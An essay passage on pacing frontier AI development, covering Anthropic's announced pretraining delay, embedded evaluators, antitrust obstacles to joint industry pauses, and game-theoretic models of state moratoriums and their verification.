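Anthropic's decision of 30 November is a better example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of developing its next model, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of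 the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. The cost to Anthropic's investors is harder to estimate. The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, reported that the shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day, but they were recovering from a fall the week before.

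Anthropic has shown this kind of restraint before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on the market, so the delay did not slow the race.

Rivals have matched one such step, which is to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Amodei proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI then pledged to do the same. An accord that several companies signed at the White House later that month called for similar steps. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and outsiders can see whether the evaluators are there. However, the blogger thezvi complains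 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. The two companies may therefore have matched each other, but with less access than they promised.

Amodei's other proposals depended on others. He wanted democratic governments to work with the industry to control the pace of development, and the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. In July he and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort of this kind. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics replied that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

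This criticism is unfair to most of the signatories. Valentini's rich citizens may press for a higher tax without paying it voluntarily, and one engineer cannot slow a company down. The criticism applies better to the chief executives, who control much of what they want the government to control. Not all of them want a slowdown. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need one, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

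Some who ask for a common rule might not welcome a complete stop even if everyone accepted it. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his rivals' refusal is not what keeps him from stopping.

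In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and control of the overall pace. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train successors. Anthropic has voluntarily started to wait 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if it binds everyone. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for shared standards, so that taking time over safety does not put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

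### Pausing together and antitrust law

An AI company can generally slow down alone legally, but an agreement among competitors to do so could break antitrust law. The United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products can look like an agreement to restrict output. Safety concerns are not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban by an engineers' society on price competition among its members. The society argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

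Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious when rival companies meet to discuss safety, because the companies can agree to do less as easily as to do more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning exhaust gases better than the rules required.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Even a public offer to stop if rivals do carries some risk, because antitrust authorities may treat it as an invitation to collude. The law restricts a company least if it pauses alone, which is the option it is least willing to take. But American law protects companies that lobby together for regulation, and Congress could exempt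 a safety agreement from antitrust law. A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not coordinating should therefore be able to show that it has asked the government for permission or an exemption.

### When a moratorium benefits a state

States can make agreements that companies cannot, but like companies they worry about losing. Suppose two equally advanced states are each trying to build a decisive AI system. A state gets 10 for being first and −10 for being second, and both get −100 if there is a catastrophe. If neither builds the system, both get 0. If both race, there is a chance *d* of a catastrophe, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each can expect −100*d*. Suppose also that a state building the system alone hurries less, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 0.75*d*.

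| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Both race | Race while the other holds back | Hold back while the other races | A self-interested state should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −8 | 3.4 | −15.4 | race, whatever the other does |
| 20% | −20 | −6.5 | −23.5 | do what the other does |
| 40% | −40 | −23 | −37 | hold back, whatever the other does |

Both states prefer a moratorium to a race in every row. When *d* is below about 12 per cent, however, each would like to cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the states need inspections and penalties. Between about 12 and 31 per cent they are in an assurance game and need only to trust each other. Above 31 per cent, each should stop even if the other does not. No one knows the true value of *d*. If one government estimates it at 5 per cent and the other at 25 per cent, the first will see a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game.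 Shared evidence about the danger may therefore help a moratorium as much as the text of a treaty.

A clear leader has less to gain from a moratorium. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, its expected payoff from racing is 6 − 106*d*, so it prefers racing to a moratorium when *d* is below about 6 per cent. The state that is behind prefers the moratorium at any level of danger. Export controls of the kind Amodei supports could therefore make China more interested in an agreement and the United States less so.

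AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin pacing AI with domestic regulation. Pacing means moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain level of capability. Much of the haste comes from companies in the same country that are only months apart, and their government can reduce it without asking any foreign state. Slowing them uses up some of the country's lead, so the policy is safer for a state that is well ahead.

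### How long a state has to respond

A state that joins a moratorium also has to consider what happens if its rival secretly breaks it. Suppose both stop when they are 12 months of full-speed work away from a decisive system. If the rival resumes at full speed, and the other state needs six months to notice and three more to restart, that state has three months left before the rival finishes. To catch up by then, it would have to work four times as fast as the rival.

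But a rival cannot easily hide a full-speed programme, because large data centres use a great deal of power. If it can conceal only enough chips to work at a quarter of full speed, it needs 48 months to finish. The other state still notices after six months, restarts three months later and finishes 12 months after that, or 21 months in all. It therefore has more than two years to spare, which it could use to negotiate instead.

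Better methods can shrink this margin. If the rival's researchers triple the efficiency of their secret programme every year, they need only about 18 months to finish, and a state that restarts after nine months is too late unless it has made similar progress. A moratorium that limits only chips therefore becomes less secure over time, but one that also covers research is harder to verify. Earlier detection helps under both kinds of moratorium. If the state noticed after two months, it would finish after 17 months, just ahead of its rival.

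More information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can move faster by taking less care. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to be less careful. Inspectors would do better to reveal whether a state is complying than how advanced its research is.

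### "Others will do it anyway"

In the 20 per cent row of the table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 35 per cent chance that the other will. If each puts that chance at 30 per cent, both race. Each then points to the other as proof that "they will do it anyway", though this was true only because both governments believed it.

AI companies can trap themselves in the same way as the ten chemists, each of whom would have refused a job if the other nine had. Anthropic's argument also assumes that developers are either careful or careless, but how careful a developer is can change. If a company keeps up with the least careful developer by taking the same risks, it is no longer the careful developer it feared the field would lack.

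The argument is not circular if at least one capable developer would carry on whatever the others did. Karnofsky believes one would, and Zuckerberg's remarks lend this view some support. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down, at some disadvantage to itself, and asked for rules that would bind both, which suggests that neither of them is such a developer. Neither can now easily claim that the other will never slow down. Similarly, an American official who says that China will never stop should consider what Chinese officials have seen the United States do.

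A developer that really would stop if others did can help break the deadlock by naming those others and saying how they could prove they had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors but has not yet named them or said what evidence would be enough. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and could include these details there.
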